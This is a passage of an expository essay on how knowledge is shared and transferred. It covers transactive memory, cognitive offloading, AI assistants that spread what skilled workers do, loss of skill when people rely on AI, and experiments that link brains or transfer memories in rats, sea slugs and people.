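A group of specialists needs a way to find the member who knows about a given subject. The psychologist Daniel Wegner called a group's joint memory transactive memory, which includes what each member knows and the members' knowledge of who knows what. He compared it to a computer network and said that for it to work, members must keep that knowledge of one another up to date, assign new information to somebody, and plan whom to ask.

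In a heart clinic, for example, everyone may know that one doctor is good with a rare heart-muscle disease and another with pacemakers. When a new drug arrives, the clinic has to decide who will learn about it. If it doesn't, two doctors may read the same trial, or neither may read it because each assumes the other has.

Such directories are hardest to build in teams whose members know different things, which is also where they would help most. *Transactive memory systems in context* (2019), which combined the results of many studies of teams, found that transactive memory tended to be stronger in teams with capable members and effective leaders, but weaker in teams whose members had more varied information. These are correlations, so the variety may not be the cause. Software could keep the directory instead. A hospital's AI assistant, for example, could tell anyone in seconds which of 5,000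 employees has treated a given disease. But a directory doesn't teach anyone the skills it lists. If the only doctor who can recognize the disease on a scan retires, nobody left at the hospital can do it.

### What people remember when they can look things up

People who rely on a store of information may learn less themselves. In 2011 Betsy Sparrow, Jenny Liu and Daniel Wegner reported in Science that people remembered less of the information they expected to have access to later, but were better at remembering where to find it. They also reported that hard general-knowledge questions made people think of the internet. They tested this with a version of the Stroop test, in which people name the color of a printed word while trying to ignore its meaning. Computer-related words slowed people down more after hard questions, which suggests they were already thinking of looking up the answers.

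A large project that repeated social-science experiments failed to reproduce that result in 2018, and *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions cause a “Google Stroop effect”*, a later replication, did not clearly support it either. The finding that people remember less of what they expect to find again has better support, though it may depend on whether they trust the storage. In a 2021 paper, Schooler and Storm found that people remembered saved information less well than deleted information only if they thought the saving was reliable.

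Experiments on cognitive offloading, in which people use an outside aid instead of their own memory, show a similar drawback. In *Consequences of cognitive offloading*, people copied patterns on a screen and could either memorize a large part of the pattern or keep looking back at the original. Looking back more often made them faster but left them with a weaker memory of the pattern. Memory also suffered when the experimenters made people rely on the screen as much as possible, so the effect wasn't only due to forgetful people looking back more. The results were less clear when people knew that a memory test was coming.

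Forgetting stored information may be sensible if it frees people to learn something else. Benjamin Storm and Sean Stone reported in 2015 that saving one file before studying another helped people remember the second. But it also helps to know something already. Gong and Yang (2024), in *Google effects on memory*, combined earlier studies and found that people with more knowledge were less susceptible to these effects. A cardiologist who looks up a dose can connect it with what she knows about the drug and would probably notice if the number were ten times too high, whereas a student might copy it down.

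### The burden of knowledge

A growing store of knowledge also takes longer to learn, which the economist Benjamin Jones calls the burden of knowledge. Each generation of inventors has to learn what earlier ones found before it can add anything. In US patent records, Jones found that the age at which inventors received their first patent was rising by about 0.6 years per decade. Team size was growing by about 17% per decade, and inventors were becoming less likely to switch fields.

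In separate work on Nobel Prize winners and great inventors, Jones estimated that those at the end of the twentieth century began producing major ideas about eight years later than those at its beginning, and didn't make up for the delay by producing more later in life. Someone who starts at 31 instead of 23 and stops at 65 has 34 productive years instead of 42, a loss of nearly a fifth.

Better explanations can reduce this burden. Once mathematicians have defined an idea, they can use its name without repeating the definition. Xie and Alanwar cite a study of Mathlib, a large library of computer-checked mathematics. It found that a definition written out in full grew exponentially with the number of layers of earlier definitions beneath it, while the version people write stayed about the same length. Students therefore don't have to retrace every step their predecessors took, but they still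 have to learn what the names mean. According to Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, students typically meet no mathematics developed after 1900 unless they take a doctorate. Jones's figures suggest that such compression hasn't kept pace with the growth of knowledge.

An AI model trained from random weights also has to learn existing knowledge from scratch, but one training run is enough for all its copies, while every person has to learn it individually.

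### An assistant that learned from the best workers

AI can also help people share knowledge. In 2025 the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond published a study of 5,172 customer-support workers who answered technical questions by text chat for a large software company. The company gave them an assistant built on a version of OpenAI's GPT. The assistant's developers had trained it further on past conversations, labeled by how well each had gone and whether a top performer had handled it. The assistant monitored each chat and suggested replies and links to technical documents, which workers could use, edit or ignore.

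Workers received the assistant at different times, so the economists could compare the change in each worker's output with the change among colleagues who didn't have it yet. This removes the effect of anything that happened to everyone at once, such as a new product. For example, if workers with the assistant went from 2.0 to 2.5 solved problems an hour while the others went from 2.0 to 2.2, the estimated effect would be 0.3 problems an hour. The evidence is weaker than a randomized experiment's because the company chose who got the assistant first.

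On average, the assistant raised the number of problems solved per hour by 15%. The gain was about 30% for less skilled and less experienced workers. Workers with two months' experience who had the assistant did as well as those with more than six months' experience who didn't. The best and most experienced workers became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly.

This is the pattern to expect if the assistant was passing on what the best workers did. Those workers had little to learn from suggestions based on their own habits, while beginners got those habits without having to discover them. The chats also fit this explanation, because the weaker workers began to write more like the stronger ones. This process resembles distillation, with the AI as the student of the top performers and then the teacher of everyone else.

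The assistant brought beginners closer to the best workers but did little to improve the best workers themselves. The method also suits customer support by text because everything a good worker does ends up in the chat. It suits cardiology less well, because a cardiologist's reports don't record where she looked on the scan.

### Whether the gains last without the tool

Workers seem to have learned something from the assistant rather than just following its instructions, which would have left the knowledge in the AI. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond found that when the assistant stopped working, workers who had used it still did better than they had before they got it. The benefit was larger for those who had used it longer or followed its suggestions more closely.

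Other studies have found the opposite. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey different kinds of help with mathematics practice. Students with an ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher on the practice problems than students without AI help, but 17% lower on a later exam taken without the chatbot. Students whose chatbot gave hints designed by teachers scored 127% higher on the practice problems, and the harm on the exam largely disappeared, but they did no better on the exam than students who had practice without AI help.

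In January 2026, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin reported a similar test with 52 programmers who were learning an unfamiliar set of software tools. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterward, compared with 67% for those without one. Among the assistant's users, programmers who asked it to explain things tended to do better than those who had it write the code.

Experts can lose skills too. A 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues examined colonoscopies at four Polish centers. Before the centers introduced AI to point out suspicious spots, doctors found at least one growth that may become cancer in 28.4% of examinations. Afterward, when they worked without the AI, they did so in 22.4%. The study compared two periods without assigning doctors at random, so differences in patients or workload may explain part of the drop.

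The customer-support workers had to read each suggestion and decide whether to send it, and then saw how the customer responded, which is close to practicing with a coach. A student who copies a finished answer gets no such practice. So whether people learn from an AI tool seems to depend largely on how much of the work they still do themselves.

### If everyone had the same perfect database

Suppose every hospital in the world contributed to one database that held every case, guideline and lecture, and anyone could search it in seconds. For a person, the time to gain something from it has several parts:

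total time = time to find it + time to read it + time to practice

A doctor who needs the dose of an unfamiliar drug might now spend 20 minutes searching and 10 seconds reading. The database would save nearly all of that time. But suppose the doctor wants to learn to recognize the rare heart disease. Finding the best guideline takes two hours, reading it takes half an hour, and learning to apply it takes 500 hours of looking at scans. The database would cut the total from 502.5 hours to about 500.5, or by 0.4%. If a thousand doctors wanted the skill, they would need about half a million hours in total, while an AI developer would train one model and copy it.

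The entries would also mean slightly different things to different readers. Xie and Alanwar cite research that found between 5 and 13 measurably different concepts of ordinary animals such as penguins among 100 people. Most of those people assumed that everyone else shared their concept. Similarly, two doctors who read "mildly thickened" in the same guideline may picture different amounts of thickening in the heart.

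Experts may be unable to put some of what they see into words, and trying to describe something can make it harder to recognize. In a replication by 22 laboratories that Xie and Alanwar cite, describing a face they had seen 20 minutes earlier made people 16 percentage points less likely to pick it out of a lineup. Adding pictures and videos to the database would help, but people would still need the 500 hours of practice to learn from thousands of them.

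AI systems could use the same database faster than people. Language models can take in several books in seconds, according to Genewein and colleagues. A person reading day and night at 238 words a minute would need about 8,000 years to read a trillion words. According to Xie and Alanwar, people have taken in only 30 million to 400 million words by the age of 20, at least a thousand times fewer than a large language model trains on. People's ability to learn so much from so few words is a strength, but it matters most where records are scarce, so it would help less with a database of everything.

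Improving the database could even widen the gap. Research papers condense a messy search into a short account and leave out the failed experiments, because human readers have little time. Xie and Alanwar cite an experiment that replaced papers with packages for AI agents, which included the failed attempts and the raw evidence. Accuracy on questions about the research rose from 72.4% to 93.7%, and success at reproducing its results rose from 57.4% to 64.4%. Few people would read such a package from beginning to end. People could keep AI systems out of their database, but then they would have to search it without AI help, which they would need more as the database grew.

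### Having access instead of knowing

People might not need to absorb the knowledge. A hospital will still diagnose patients with a rare disease if its AI can recognize the disease, even if its doctors can't. In this view, the proper comparison is between AI alone and people with AI. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that better technology keeps expanding what people can do. In the extreme case, people could match a superintelligent AI on any task by building one and having it do the task.

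Genewein and colleagues exclude this case from their definition of superintelligence, which compares AI with large groups of experts who have only the technology of 2010. But they also consider a definition under which AI is superintelligent once adding a large group of people to it barely changes its performance. That gives a practical test of the reply. People are contributing something as long as they do better with AI than the same AI does alone. Once they don't, having access no longer means keeping up in any useful sense. Genewein and colleagues add that even then AI would need people to decide which results are worth having.

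Deciding takes very little bandwidth. Choosing one of 1,024 plans conveys 10 bits, which a person can do in about a second by Zheng and Meister's estimate. The difficulty is knowing which to choose. If each plan is 500 words long:

1,024 × 500 ÷ 238 ≈ 2,150 minutes ≈ 36 hours

An AI can narrow the list to three plans and summarize each in a paragraph, but it then makes most of the decision itself, and the person has to trust its selection.

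How much this matters depends on whether people can check the result without following the work. OpenAI's agents wrote 130 billion tokens on the Navier–Stokes problem, which would take one person nearly 800 years to read without a break, assuming three words to every four tokens. Nobody had to read it all, because a computer could check the finished proof. Someone who can state a mathematical question precisely can therefore direct agents that know much more mathematics than they do.

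A diagnosis can't be checked this way. A hospital can compare the AI's past readings with what later happened to patients, but this shows how often the AI is right, not whether it is right about today's patient. Checking today's reading requires someone who can look at the scan and disagree with the AI, and the Polish study suggests that doctors may lose some of this ability if the AI usually does the looking. Hospitals could have doctors record their own reading of some scans before seeing the AI's, but this would slow the work down, and each new doctor would still need the 500 hours of practice.

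## Experiments that send signals or memories from one brain to another

A direct link between brains would bypass the eyes and ears, which people need to use even the best database. Some developers hope it could also carry knowledge that nobody can put into words. Rao, Stocco and colleagues (2014), in *A Direct Brain-to-Brain Interface in Humans*, give the example of a surgeon, who can't simply tell a novice how to move the fingers because people have no conscious access to their own fine motor control.

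A brain-to-brain interface has two parts. One records activity from the sender's brain through electrodes on the scalp or inside the brain. The other makes neurons fire in the receiver's brain, using electric current, a magnetic pulse or, in animals, light. The most ambitious experiments need surgery, so researchers have done them on animals.

### A trained rat's signals in an untrained rat

In *Donor/recipient enhancement of memory in rat hippocampus* (2013), Deadwyler, Berger and colleagues came close to passing a memory between two rats. In each trial, a lever came out on the left or the right, and the rat pressed it. After a delay, levers came out on both sides, and the rat got water if it pressed the one it hadn't pressed earlier, so it had to remember which side it had pressed.

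The researchers had implanted 32 fine wires in each rat's hippocampus, a part of the brain essential for forming new memories. In well-trained rats, the pattern of neural firing during the first press predicted whether the rat would later choose correctly. A computer model detected the patterns that came before correct choices and turned them into pulses of current.

Six trained rats were the donors. The five recipients knew the game but had never had to wait more than about three seconds. A donor and a recipient played at the same time in separate chambers, and both always got the same first lever. Whenever the donor's hippocampus produced a good pattern, the equipment sent the matching pulses to the recipient's hippocampus as the recipient pressed its own lever. The recipient then had to wait 8, 12 or 16 seconds. Recipients chose correctly more often with the pulses than without them, though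 less often than fully trained rats.

Deadwyler and colleagues conclude that a memory code passed from one rat to the other. The pulses came many seconds before the choice, so they can't simply have triggered a movement. They didn't help when the researchers scrambled the pattern or delivered it three seconds late. Pulses based on the recipient's own patterns didn't help either, which suggests the donor's training added something.

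But the recipient did not need the donor's memory, because it had just pressed the same lever itself. A memory would clearly have passed if the recipient had seen no first lever, or one on the opposite side, and had still chosen the lever indicated by the donor's signal. The experiment could not test this, because both rats always got the same lever. The results therefore also fit a more modest explanation, in which the recipient already had the fact and the donor's pattern helped to store it firmly. Even if a memory did pass, each transfer carried at most one bit, because there were only two possible memories.

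Two donors produced very similar patterns, and the same recipient did about equally well with either. This is encouraging for brain links because it suggests that a rough match between brains is enough when the signal only has to distinguish left from right.

### A signal passed along a chain of rats

Pais-Vieira, Chiuffa and colleagues (2015), in *Building an organic computing device with multiple interconnected brains*, linked three rats in a chain. They implanted electrodes in the part of each rat's brain that handles touch, and gave the first rat one of two patterns of electrical pulses. A computer worked out from the activity of the rat's neurons which pattern it had received, then sent that pattern to the second rat. The process continued to the third rat and back to the first. The signal survived only if the computer identified the pattern correctly at all four steps, which guessing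 would achieve in 6.25% of cases:

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0625

The chain succeeded in 35% of cases. If all four steps were equally reliable, each worked about 77% of the time, since 0.77⁴ is about 0.35.

The paper calls this the storage and retrieval of a tactile memory, but the computer held the message between steps. It reduced each rat's response to one of two labels and then sent the next rat a preset pattern. Nothing else about one rat's brain activity reached the next rat. The rats got nearly a quarter of the messages wrong.

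In another test, the computer combined recordings from four rats that had all received the same pulses. It identified the pattern in 74% of trials, compared with 61% for individual rats. This benefit of connecting brains comes from averaging several noisy recordings, and no rat learned anything from the others.

### RNA from trained sea slugs

Other researchers have tried to transfer a memory by injecting RNA, a molecule that cells copy from their DNA. Some kinds of RNA help control which genes are active. In *RNA from Trained Aplysia Can Induce an Epigenetic Engram for Long-Term Sensitization*, Bédécarrats, Chen and colleagues (2018) gave sea slugs a series of electric shocks to the tail on two days. Afterward, a light touch made the trained animals pull in their siphon, a fleshy spout, for an average of 56 seconds, compared with about one second for untrained animals.

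The researchers then extracted RNA from the nervous systems of both groups and injected it into slugs that had never been shocked. A day later, seven slugs given RNA from trained animals pulled in their siphons for an average of 38 seconds, compared with 5 seconds for seven given RNA from untrained animals. A drug that blocks one way of chemically marking DNA prevented the effect. Slugs also need this marking for ordinary learning of this kind. In a dish, RNA from trained animals made sensory neurons fire 57% more but had no clear effect on motor neurons, the same pattern that real training produces.

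Researchers made similar claims in the 1960s. They reported that flatworms could acquire a memory by eating trained flatworms, and that rats could acquire one from injections of RNA, but many other laboratories tried and failed to repeat such results. Bédécarrats and colleagues argue that their case is stronger because they found matching changes in single neurons, and biologists understand this sea slug reflex exceptionally well. But their groups were small, and one comparison group in the drug test had only three animals.

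There is also a dispute about whether these measurements show that the slugs received a memory. The neuroscientist Tomás Ryan told The Guardian in 2018 that the extract probably contained something that flips a switch for a very basic response. The shocked slugs had become more reactive. Reactivity is a single setting that can go up or down, so a substance could raise it without containing any record of the shocks. The cardiologist's skill, by contrast, depends on distinguishing many kinds of scan, and the experiment gives no reason to think that injected RNA could make the changes this requires in the right neurons. The method was also a poor way to reach many receivers, since each injection used the nervous systems of four or five trained animals.

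### Memories without an experience

Experimenters can also give an animal a memory of something that never happened to it. In 2019 Gisella Vetere, Paul Frankland and colleagues reported doing this in mice. They used light to activate the small cluster of nerve endings that responds to one smell and, at the same time, either a pathway that signals something good or one that signals something bad. When the mice later encountered the smell for the first time, they approached or avoided it depending on which pathway the researchers had activated.

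The same year, Wenchan Zhao, Todd Roberts and colleagues published an experiment that came closer to teaching a skill. Young zebra finches normally learn their song by listening to an adult. The researchers used light to activate a pathway in the brains of young birds that had no adult to copy, and varied how long each pulse of light lasted. Birds that received longer pulses later sang songs with longer notes. The pulses supplied a target, but the birds still had to practice to match it.

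These experiments show more clearly than the rat experiments that a memory can enter a brain without the usual experience. But the researchers composed the memories themselves rather than copying them from another animal. They could do this because they already knew which cells respond to the smell and which pathway affects the length of a note. To write the cardiologist's skill into a brain, they would need the same kind of knowledge about how the brain reads heart scans, and that skill involves far more than one smell or the length of one note.

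### Links between people

The best-known links between human brains don't require surgery. Electrodes on the sender's scalp record brain waves using a method called EEG. A magnetic coil against the receiver's head delivers a brief pulse that makes the neurons beneath it fire.

Rao and colleagues first tried this in 2013 and then tested three pairs of people on a computer game. The sender could see rockets flying toward a city but had no controls. The receiver, in a building a mile away, had a touchpad but couldn't see the game. To fire a cannon at a rocket, the sender imagined moving their right hand. A computer detected the change in brain waves and triggered a pulse over the part of the receiver's brain that controls the hand. The receiver's hand jerked up and fell back onto the touchpad, which fired the cannon. The whole transmission took about 0.65 seconds, most of which was the hand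 moving.

The three pairs destroyed 83%, 25% and 38% of the rockets. They destroyed none when the researchers turned the coil so that its pulse couldn't move the hand. The receivers' hands responded reliably, so most failures came from errors in reading the senders' brain waves. The first pair, which hit the most rockets, also shot down 38% of the friendly planes. Each block of 10 or 16 turns transferred about 4 to 13 bits. For safety, the researchers left at least 20 seconds between pulses, which capped the rate at 0.05 bits a second.

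The receiver learned nothing about rockets from the pulse. Stocco, Prat and colleagues (2015) point out in *Playing 20 Questions with the Mind* that the receivers in this experiment didn't feel a wish to move the hand. The link operated a muscle but did not pass on the fine control that a surgeon would want to teach, and the receiver's hand was no more skillful afterward.

*Conscious Brain-to-Brain Communication in Humans Using Non-Invasive Technologies* (Grau, Ginhoux and colleagues, 2014) describes an experiment that sent signals the receiver could consciously perceive. Following instructions on a screen, a sender in India imagined moving their hands to send a 1 or their feet to send a 0. A computer emailed each bit to France, where a robot placed a coil over the receiver's visual cortex. In one position, a pulse from the coil made the receiver see a flash of light, which meant 1. With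 the coil turned 90 degrees, the receiver saw no flash, which meant 0.

The researchers sent the word "hola" to one receiver and "ciao" to another. Each word took 20 bits, and they sent it seven times over so that a majority vote could correct mistakes:

20 × 7 = 140 bits

At two bits a minute, a four-letter word therefore took 70 minutes. The repetition was necessary because 11% of the bits in the first transmission arrived wrong. If errors occurred independently, a single copy of the word would have had about a 10% chance of arriving intact. Sending seven copies and taking a majority vote on each bit would have raised that to about 92%.

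Errors also reduce how much each bit is worth, because the receiver doesn't know which ones are wrong. If a fraction e of the bits are wrong, each one carries this much information:

1 + e × log₂(e) + (1 − e) × log₂(1 − e)

With 11% errors, each transmitted bit carried only 0.5 bits of information, so the true rate was about one bit a minute. With the 4% errors in the second transmission, it was about 1.5 bits a minute. The receivers never experienced a word. They reported flashes, which represented bits in an order the researchers had scrambled, and somebody then decoded the reports into words.

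Stocco and colleagues used flashes in one person's vision to convey another person's answers to yes-or-no questions. The answerer thought of an object from a list of eight, such as a shark or a dog. The questioner used a mouse to choose questions, such as "Can it fly?" The answerer replied by looking at one of two lights that flickered at different speeds, which produced different brain waves. The questioner saw a flash for yes and no flash for no. Three correct answers were enough to identify the object.

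Five pairs found the right object in 72% of games. In control games a plastic spacer weakened the pulse, and they succeeded in 18%, close to the 12.5% expected from guessing. Reading the answers was 93.5% accurate and receiving them was 94% accurate, which sounds better than the final result because errors build up over three questions:

(0.935 × 0.94)³ ≈ 0.68

On average, 30 answers transferred 16 bits. If each answer took the full 23 seconds allowed, the rate was about 1.4 bits a minute. Stocco and colleagues acknowledge that the pairs could probably have identified every object correctly by talking. They argue that the link could help someone who can't speak or doesn't share a language with the other person.

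*BrainNet* (Jiang, Stocco and colleagues, 2019) describes a later version from the same university that connected three people. In a game similar to Tetris, two senders could see where a falling block had to go. The receiver couldn't see the gap but had to decide whether to rotate the block. The receiver saw a flash if a sender advised yes and no flash if the sender advised no, with eight seconds between the two senders' pulses. The receiver then answered through EEG, and the senders could correct a wrong decision. Five groups averaged 81% correct, compared with 50% for guessing.

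The software reversed one sender's advice on 10 of the 16 blocks, and the receivers gradually learned to rely on the other sender. Each decision from the reliable sender carried about 0.34 bits about what the receiver did, compared with 0.05 for the unreliable sender. People can therefore judge whom to trust from flashes alone, as they do with ordinary advice. But the flashes had meaning only because the researchers had explained the game and the code to everyone in words.

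More recent work with animals has improved the equipment. *High‐Precision, Low‐Threshold Neuromodulation With Ultraflexible Electrode Arrays for Brain‐to‐Brain Interfaces* (2025) describes a person using brain waves to steer two mice via flexible electrodes in the mice's brains. The person could choose from eight commands, such as turning both mice left, so each command carried up to three bits. Like the rocket game, this was remote control. The January 2026 review *Multi-Level Perception Systems in Fusion of Lifeforms* still gives the 2014 flash experiment and BrainNet as its examples of links between people without surgery.

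### Reading from implants

Implants can read from a human brain much faster than EEG. Most of them help paralyzed people communicate. *Invasive Brain–Computer Interface for Communication*, a 2025 review, lists a patient who typed about three correct characters a minute by moving a cursor, though the system worked for 76 days without recalibration. According to *Brain–Computer Interfaces with Intracortical Implants for Motor and Communication Functions Compensation* (2024), better cursor systems averaged 39 characters a minute. Another patient imagined writing letters with a pen and reached 90. The 2025 review gives 115 as the usual speed for typing on a smartphone.

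An implant has since nearly matched that speed. Mass General Brigham's *Brain Computer Interface Enables Rapid Communication for Two People with Paralysis* (2026) describes a system in which each letter on a keyboard corresponds to a particular finger moving up, down or into a curl. The user attempts the movement, electrodes in the motor cortex record the activity, and a language model corrects likely mistakes. One of the two participants reached 110 characters, or 22 words, a minute, with 1.6% of the words wrong. If each letter carries about one bit, as Zheng and Meister assume for English text, then:

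110 letters per minute × 1 bit ÷ 60 ≈ 1.8 bits per second

Decoding attempted speech can be faster. In 2023 Francis Willett and colleagues did this at 62 words a minute for a woman with ALS who could no longer speak clearly, but got nearly a quarter of the words wrong. In 2024 Nicholas Card and colleagues reduced the error rate to about 2.5% for a man with ALS, who used their system at about 32 words a minute.

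Accuracy figures can mislead when a system knows only a few words. Jayalath, Ballyk and Parker Jones (2026), in *A Common Measure of Communication for Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces*, propose multiplying the information a system conveys about the words it knows by the chance that it knows the word the user wants. Suppose a user may want any of 1,000 equally likely words. A system that knows 50 of them and never makes a mistake conveys:

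50 ÷ 1,000 × log₂(50) ≈ 0.28 bits per intended word

A system that covers all 1,000 words but gets half of them wrong conveys 3.98 bits, about 14 times as much. A 50-word system might let a patient ask for water but wouldn't let a cardiologist discuss a scan. A limited vocabulary is less of a problem for typing, because letters can spell any word.

All these systems detect attempts to move the fingers or the mouth. They could let a paralyzed cardiologist dictate what she sees on a scan, but they don't capture the skill she uses to interpret it.

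*SONIC*, a preprint about an implant from the company Paradromics, reports a much higher figure in sheep, over 200 bits a second with a delay of 56 milliseconds. Researchers played the sheep rapid sequences of tones and recorded from the part of the brain that processes sound. A neural network then identified the tones from the recordings. Because the researchers knew which tones they had played, they could calculate how much information came through. Perkins, Trumpis and colleagues (2026), in the company's conference poster *Information transfer rate exceeds 200 bits/second*, estimate about 10 bits a second for electrodes on the brain's surface and 1 for implants in blood vessels. The company sells neither of these rival types, so independent estimates would be more convincing.

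The information entered through the sheep's ears and the implant picked up the brain's response, so the sheep weren't sending a message. The result shows that the implant can carry far more than the roughly 10 bits a second at which Zheng and Meister think people act on purpose. A person with such an implant therefore probably couldn't dictate 20 times as fast. The spare capacity would be useful mainly for reading brain activity that the person isn't deliberately turning into words, and somebody would first have to work out what that activity means.

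### Writing to the brain

Sending signals into the nervous system works best where it replaces a sense. A cochlear implant turns sound into electric current and delivers it to the nerve from the ear to the brain. Many deaf people can follow speech with one, so it can convey speech at close to the normal rate. But its users still learn from speech as everyone else does.

Implants inside the brain can produce simple sensations. In 2021, Sharlene Flesher and colleagues reported on a paralyzed man who controlled a robotic arm through an implant. When they also stimulated the part of his brain that handles touch, so that he could feel the robotic hand make contact, his median time for a set of tasks fell from 20.9 to 10.2 seconds. With the added signal, he knew at once when he had hold of an object.

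Michael Beauchamp and colleagues reported in 2020 that they could trace letter shapes by stimulating one point of the visual cortex after another, much like drawing a letter on someone's palm. Blind participants recognized up to 86 shapes a minute. The researchers used only a few shapes, but if people could recognize the whole alphabet this fast, they could read about 17 words a minute.

Focused ultrasound doesn't require surgery and can reach deeper and smaller targets than a magnetic coil. *Neurotechnology for enhancing human operation of robotic and semi-autonomous systems* (2025) gives its precision deep in the brain as a couple of millimeters. A piece of cortex that size contains many thousands of neurons, so even a well-aimed beam can't change the particular connections that distinguish one memory from another.

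Building on the work with rats, some researchers have tried to improve human memory by stimulating the hippocampus in epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in the brain for medical reasons. In 2018 Robert Hampson and colleagues recorded the patterns of hippocampal activity that came before correct answers on a picture-memory test, then played each patient's own patterns back during tests with new pictures. This improved memory by about 35%.

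In 2024 Brent Roeder, Hampson and colleagues made a fixed stimulation pattern for each type of picture, such as animals or tools. They tested every patient on every type and found a clear change in memory in 22.4% of the combinations of patient and picture type. Nearly two-thirds of the changes were improvements and the rest were losses. Among patients with poor memory who received stimulation on both sides of the brain, memory changed in 37.9% of combinations, with more than four improvements for every loss.

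The device sometimes makes memory worse, so it is far from a reliable way to write memories. The patients had also seen the pictures themselves, just as the untrained rats had pressed the lever themselves, so the device didn't supply the content. The patterns came from each patient's own brain. To transfer a memory, a link would have to make one person's pattern work in another person who had never seen the picture.

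### Brain links beside ordinary speech

The main obstacle is how little information each receiver gets, not the number of receivers. Rao and colleagues note that their software could already send one person's signal to many others. The table roughly compares the experiments by how long each would take to send a 100,000-word textbook, which contains about 500,000 bits at one bit per letter. It ignores errors and leaves out the sheep experiment, which involved no message.

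| Channel | What arrives | Bits per second | Time to send the textbook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket game, two people | A jerk of the hand | At most 0.05 | At least 116 days |
| India to France, two people | A flash or no flash | 0.03 | 174 days |
| Question game, two people | A flash or no flash | About 0.02 | About 250 days |
| BrainNet, three people | A flash or no flash | At most 0.125 | At least 46 days |
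| Typing implant (reading only) | Text on a screen | 1.8 | 76 hours |
| Speech implant of 2023 (reading only) | Text on a screen | About 5 | 27 hours |
| Shapes in the visual cortex (writing only) | Letters, if the whole alphabet worked | About 1.4 | 97 hours |
| Ordinary speech | Spoken words | 13 | 11 hours |

A complete link can be no faster than its slower half. If engineers connected the speech implant to the one that draws letters, sending the textbook would take about 97 hours, almost nine times as long as reading it aloud, and the recipient would still get it as text.

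## Whether understanding the brain would make memories transferable

Even a fast link between two brains would be little use if nobody knew what the signals meant. To pass the cardiologist's skill to a trainee, engineers would have to find the physical changes in the cardiologist's brain that store it, work out which changes would have the same effect in the trainee's brain, and make them without damaging anything else the trainee knows. So far, neuroscientists have made the most progress in comparing activity between brains.

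### The same knowledge in different neurons

Two cardiologists use different neurons to recognize the same disease, much as artificial networks with different starting weights arrange their hidden units differently. Within a single brain, the neurons that respond to a familiar thing also change over days and weeks, which neuroscientists call representational drift. *Changes in perceptual sampling contribute to representational drift* (2026) describes an influential study by Driscoll and others, who recorded from mice in a maze they had already mastered. The places that individual neurons responded to gradually shifted. A program trained to read one day's recordings did increasingly worse on recordings from later days.

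Peters, Hope and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinated Representational Drift Across the Mouse Cortex*, followed more than 110,000 neurons in six mice over 47 days. They compared the activity at each place in a maze on different days, using a correlation on which 1 means identical. It averaged 0.47 between one session and the next, about three and a half days later, and 0.12 between the sessions furthest apart. The decline fitted this curve:

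similarity = 0.505 × e^(−sessions apart ÷ 9.5)

The similarity therefore halves about every 23 days, and a list of which neurons respond to which place would be badly out of date within two months.

However, the patterns shifted together, much like the points of a rotating shape, so places with similar patterns at the start still had similar patterns later. An engineer could therefore update the list by finding the rotation, without working out the meaning of every neuron again.

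Some of the drift may not be a change in memory. The drift remained after Peters and colleagues controlled for the animals' position, speed and pushing force, but these measures don't include where the mice were looking. *Changes in perceptual sampling* attributes some drift to differences in how an animal takes in the same scene. Drift also varies between neurons. *Single‐Field Evolution Rule Governs the Dynamics of Representational Drift* (2025) notes that some neurons in the hippocampus keep responding to the same place for a very long time.

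It may be possible to slow this drift. In *The dentate gyrus controls hippocampal representational drift*, GoodSmith, Madar and colleagues (2026) markedly reduced it in one part of the mouse hippocampus by quieting cells in another part that sends signals there. But neuroscientists think those cells help animals tell similar experiences apart, so quieting them in a person could do harm.

### Matching activity across people

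If drift is like a rotation, perhaps the difference between two people is too. This is the idea behind hyperalignment, a method that Haxby, Guntupalli and colleagues (2020) review in *Hyperalignment*. Volunteers watch the same film in an fMRI scanner, which uses blood flow to estimate activity at thousands of spots in the brain. Suppose the scanner measured only two spots in each of two cardiologists while they looked at heart scans, with 0 meaning average activity:

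| What the scan shows | Cardiologist A | Cardiologist B |
|---|---|---|
| Common disease | 2, 0 | 0, 2 |
| Rare disease | 0, 1 | −1, 0 |
| Healthy heart | 1, 1 | −1, 1 |

Spot by spot, the two brains seem to have little in common. But a simple rule turns A's numbers into B's:

B's first spot = −(A's second spot)

B's second spot = A's first spot

This is a quarter turn, which keeps the distance between any two patterns the same. A program could learn the rule from the two diseases and then correctly predict B's response to the healthy heart.

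In real brains the match is much rougher. In one test, a program used other people's brain activity to identify which short segment of a film a person was watching. It was right 1.0% of the time on average when researchers lined up the brains by anatomy alone, and 13.7% of the time with hyperalignment, compared with less than 0.1% for guessing. Alignment rules learned from a film also work in other experiments. After hyperalignment, a program could identify which still pictures a person was seeing at least as well from other people's data as from that person's own, because there was more data from other people.

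A related method, the shared response model, describes everyone's brain activity with a smaller set of numbers that the group has in common. This removes noise and often improves the match. The drawback for passing on expertise is that the method also treats activity found in only one person's brain as noise.

The level of detail is also far too coarse to show how a brain stores a skill. *The neural basis of intelligence in fine-grained cortical topographies* aligned people's brains at 59,412 points. The human cortex has about 16 billion neurons:

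16 billion ÷ 59,412 ≈ 270,000 neurons per point

Even so, the patterns are somewhat related to what people remember. Kim, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Natural language processing captures memory content associated with shared neural patterns*, analyzed recordings of 24 people who watched two short cartoons and then described them from memory. The more alike two people's descriptions of an event were, the more alike their brain activity had been, both while they watched it and while they recalled it. This could help researchers estimate whether two people have understood a story the same way, but it doesn't let them read the story from one brain and put it in another.

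Electrodes inside the skull give much better timing. In *A shared linguistic space for transmitting our thoughts from brain to brain*, Zada, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) recorded brain activity from five pairs of epilepsy patients as they chatted. The researchers trained a program to predict the speaker's brain activity from the numbers that GPT-2, an early language model, uses to represent each word in its context. The same program could partly predict the listener's activity. The match was best between the speaker's activity about 0.4 seconds before a word began and the listener's about 0.1 seconds after. The match almost disappeared when the researchers replaced GPT-2's numbers with random ones.

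So the same content appears in one brain and then in another, but it gets there through speech. According to *Interpersonal Agreement and Disagreement During Face-to-Face Dialogue*, an earlier study by Stephens and others found that the speaker's and listener's brain activity matched more closely when the listener understood a story better, and much less when the listener didn't know the language. Zada and colleagues also found that the relationship between the speaker's and listener's activity differed between conversations, so they haven't found a mapping that would work for any two people.

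### Translating between artificial networks

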